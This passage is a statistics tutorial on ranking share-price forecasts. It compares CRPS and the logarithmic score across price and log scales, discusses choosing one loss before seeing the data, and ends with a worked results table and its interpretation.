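One widely used proper rule is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the price will be at most $z$, and the indicator is 1 if the actual price is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For a point forecast, CRPS equals the absolute error. For forecasts one step ahead, adding the last known price to the price change shifts the forecast distribution and the outcome by the same amount, so CRPS is the same for prices and price changes.

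CRPS on prices and CRPS on log prices can still rank models differently. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) compared raw and log scales using seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries, one to four weeks ahead. They scored each forecast twice with a quantile-based approximation of CRPS, once on the original counts and once after adding 1 and taking logarithms.

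The rankings changed noticeably between the two scales, although an average of the hub's models came first on both. The models' order on any single forecast usually stayed much the same. The changes came mainly from averaging scores across forecasts, because large outbreaks dominated the average on the original scale. Models that missed a peak did worse on the original scale, and models that missed the start of a new wave did worse on the log scale. For share prices, the equivalent errors would be missing a fall from a high price and missing a rise from a low one.

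Bosse and colleagues warn that the logarithm must be applied to forecasts and outcomes before scoring, not to the score itself. In one of their simulations, the logarithm of the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, but taking the logarithm of the CRPS gave the best expected score to a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.9, so it rewarded overconfidence. Dividing by the later outcome can also make a score improper, but dividing by the last known value does not.

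The *logarithmic score*, minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, avoids the question of scale. If $f$ is the forecast density of the price and $g$ that of the log price, then $f(y) = g(\ln y)/y$, so

$$-\ln f(y) = -\ln g(\ln y) + \ln y$$

The last term is the same for every model, so the score differences between models stay the same. This also holds for the joint distribution of a whole path, whether the analyst scores prices, increments or log returns. Switching between these series therefore does not reverse model rankings under the logarithmic score.

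The logarithmic score is very sensitive to extreme outcomes. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1, an outcome six standard deviations from the mean scores 18.9, about as much as 13 ordinary outcomes combined. A few crash days can therefore decide a ranking of share-price models. The score also requires a forecast density, which many models do not provide.

Proper scoring rules can also rank the same forecasts differently. Patton simulated daily US stock returns and compared two forecasts of them, a normal distribution and the empirical distribution of the previous 100 returns. The normal distribution did better on CRPS when both tails had equal weight, but worse when the score concentrated on large losses.

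### One preset loss or several

Because losses often disagree, Patton recommends telling forecasters the single loss that will decide the ranking. They can then fit their models to it, although Patton notes that another fitting method may forecast better in small samples. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) adds that the analyst should choose the loss before looking at the data, so nobody can manipulate the ranking. In the four-quarter example, the developer of either model could find two respectable measures that rank their own model first.

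A single loss may not suit every reader, because the same error can cost them different amounts. Ehm and colleagues mention national weather centers, whose forecasts serve many kinds of users, and cases in which costs are unknown or confidential. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on several scales, or combining the scores with weights that reflect the user's priorities. Patton warns that averaging several measures can hide a model's real advantage on one of them.

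It is probably better to rank the models by one loss chosen in advance and report a few others for readers for whom errors have different consequences. Each additional loss should be tied to a specific user, such as a buyer of a fixed number of shares, and the comparison should include every model's score on it. Publishing the forecasts and actual prices lets anyone with another loss function calculate their own ranking.

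Rules for excluding data should also be set in advance. Bosse and colleagues left out about 13 percent of observations as data anomalies, and up to 0.2 percent of each model's forecasts because their errors were large enough to distort the averages. They were illustrating the effect of a log scale, and they say an ordinary comparison of models should usually keep such forecasts.

### A sample results table

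Suppose the analyst chose the absolute log ratio in advance, on behalf of an investor who cares about relative errors. For the four-quarter example, the table could look like this:

| Model | Absolute log ratio × 100 (preset loss) | Relative to no-change | Diebold–Mariano p-value against B | MAE on prices (dollars) | MAE on price changes (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.30 | 0.19 | – | 4.00 | 4.00 |
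| A | 6.79 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| No-change | 28.49 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 17.50 | 17.50 |

A note should also state that the forecasts are medians made one quarter ahead from four forecast origins, and that each starts from the last observed price. The p-values are two-sided, use the loss chosen in advance, and include the small-sample adjustment.

B ranks first on the preset loss for these four quarters. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.05, and A's by about 1.07. Both models had much smaller errors than the no-change forecast (see the next column).

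The p-value of 0.71 means that B's lead over A is well within what chance would produce, so the investor has no good reason to expect it to continue. The p-value of 0.01 for the no-change forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only four origins it relies heavily on the assumption that the loss differences are normally distributed. A real comparison needs many more origins.

The MAE on prices is relevant to someone who buys a fixed number of shares. It is slightly lower for A, but this does not overturn the ranking on the preset loss. The MAE on price changes is only a check on the calculations, since it must equal the MAE on prices for one-step-ahead forecasts.
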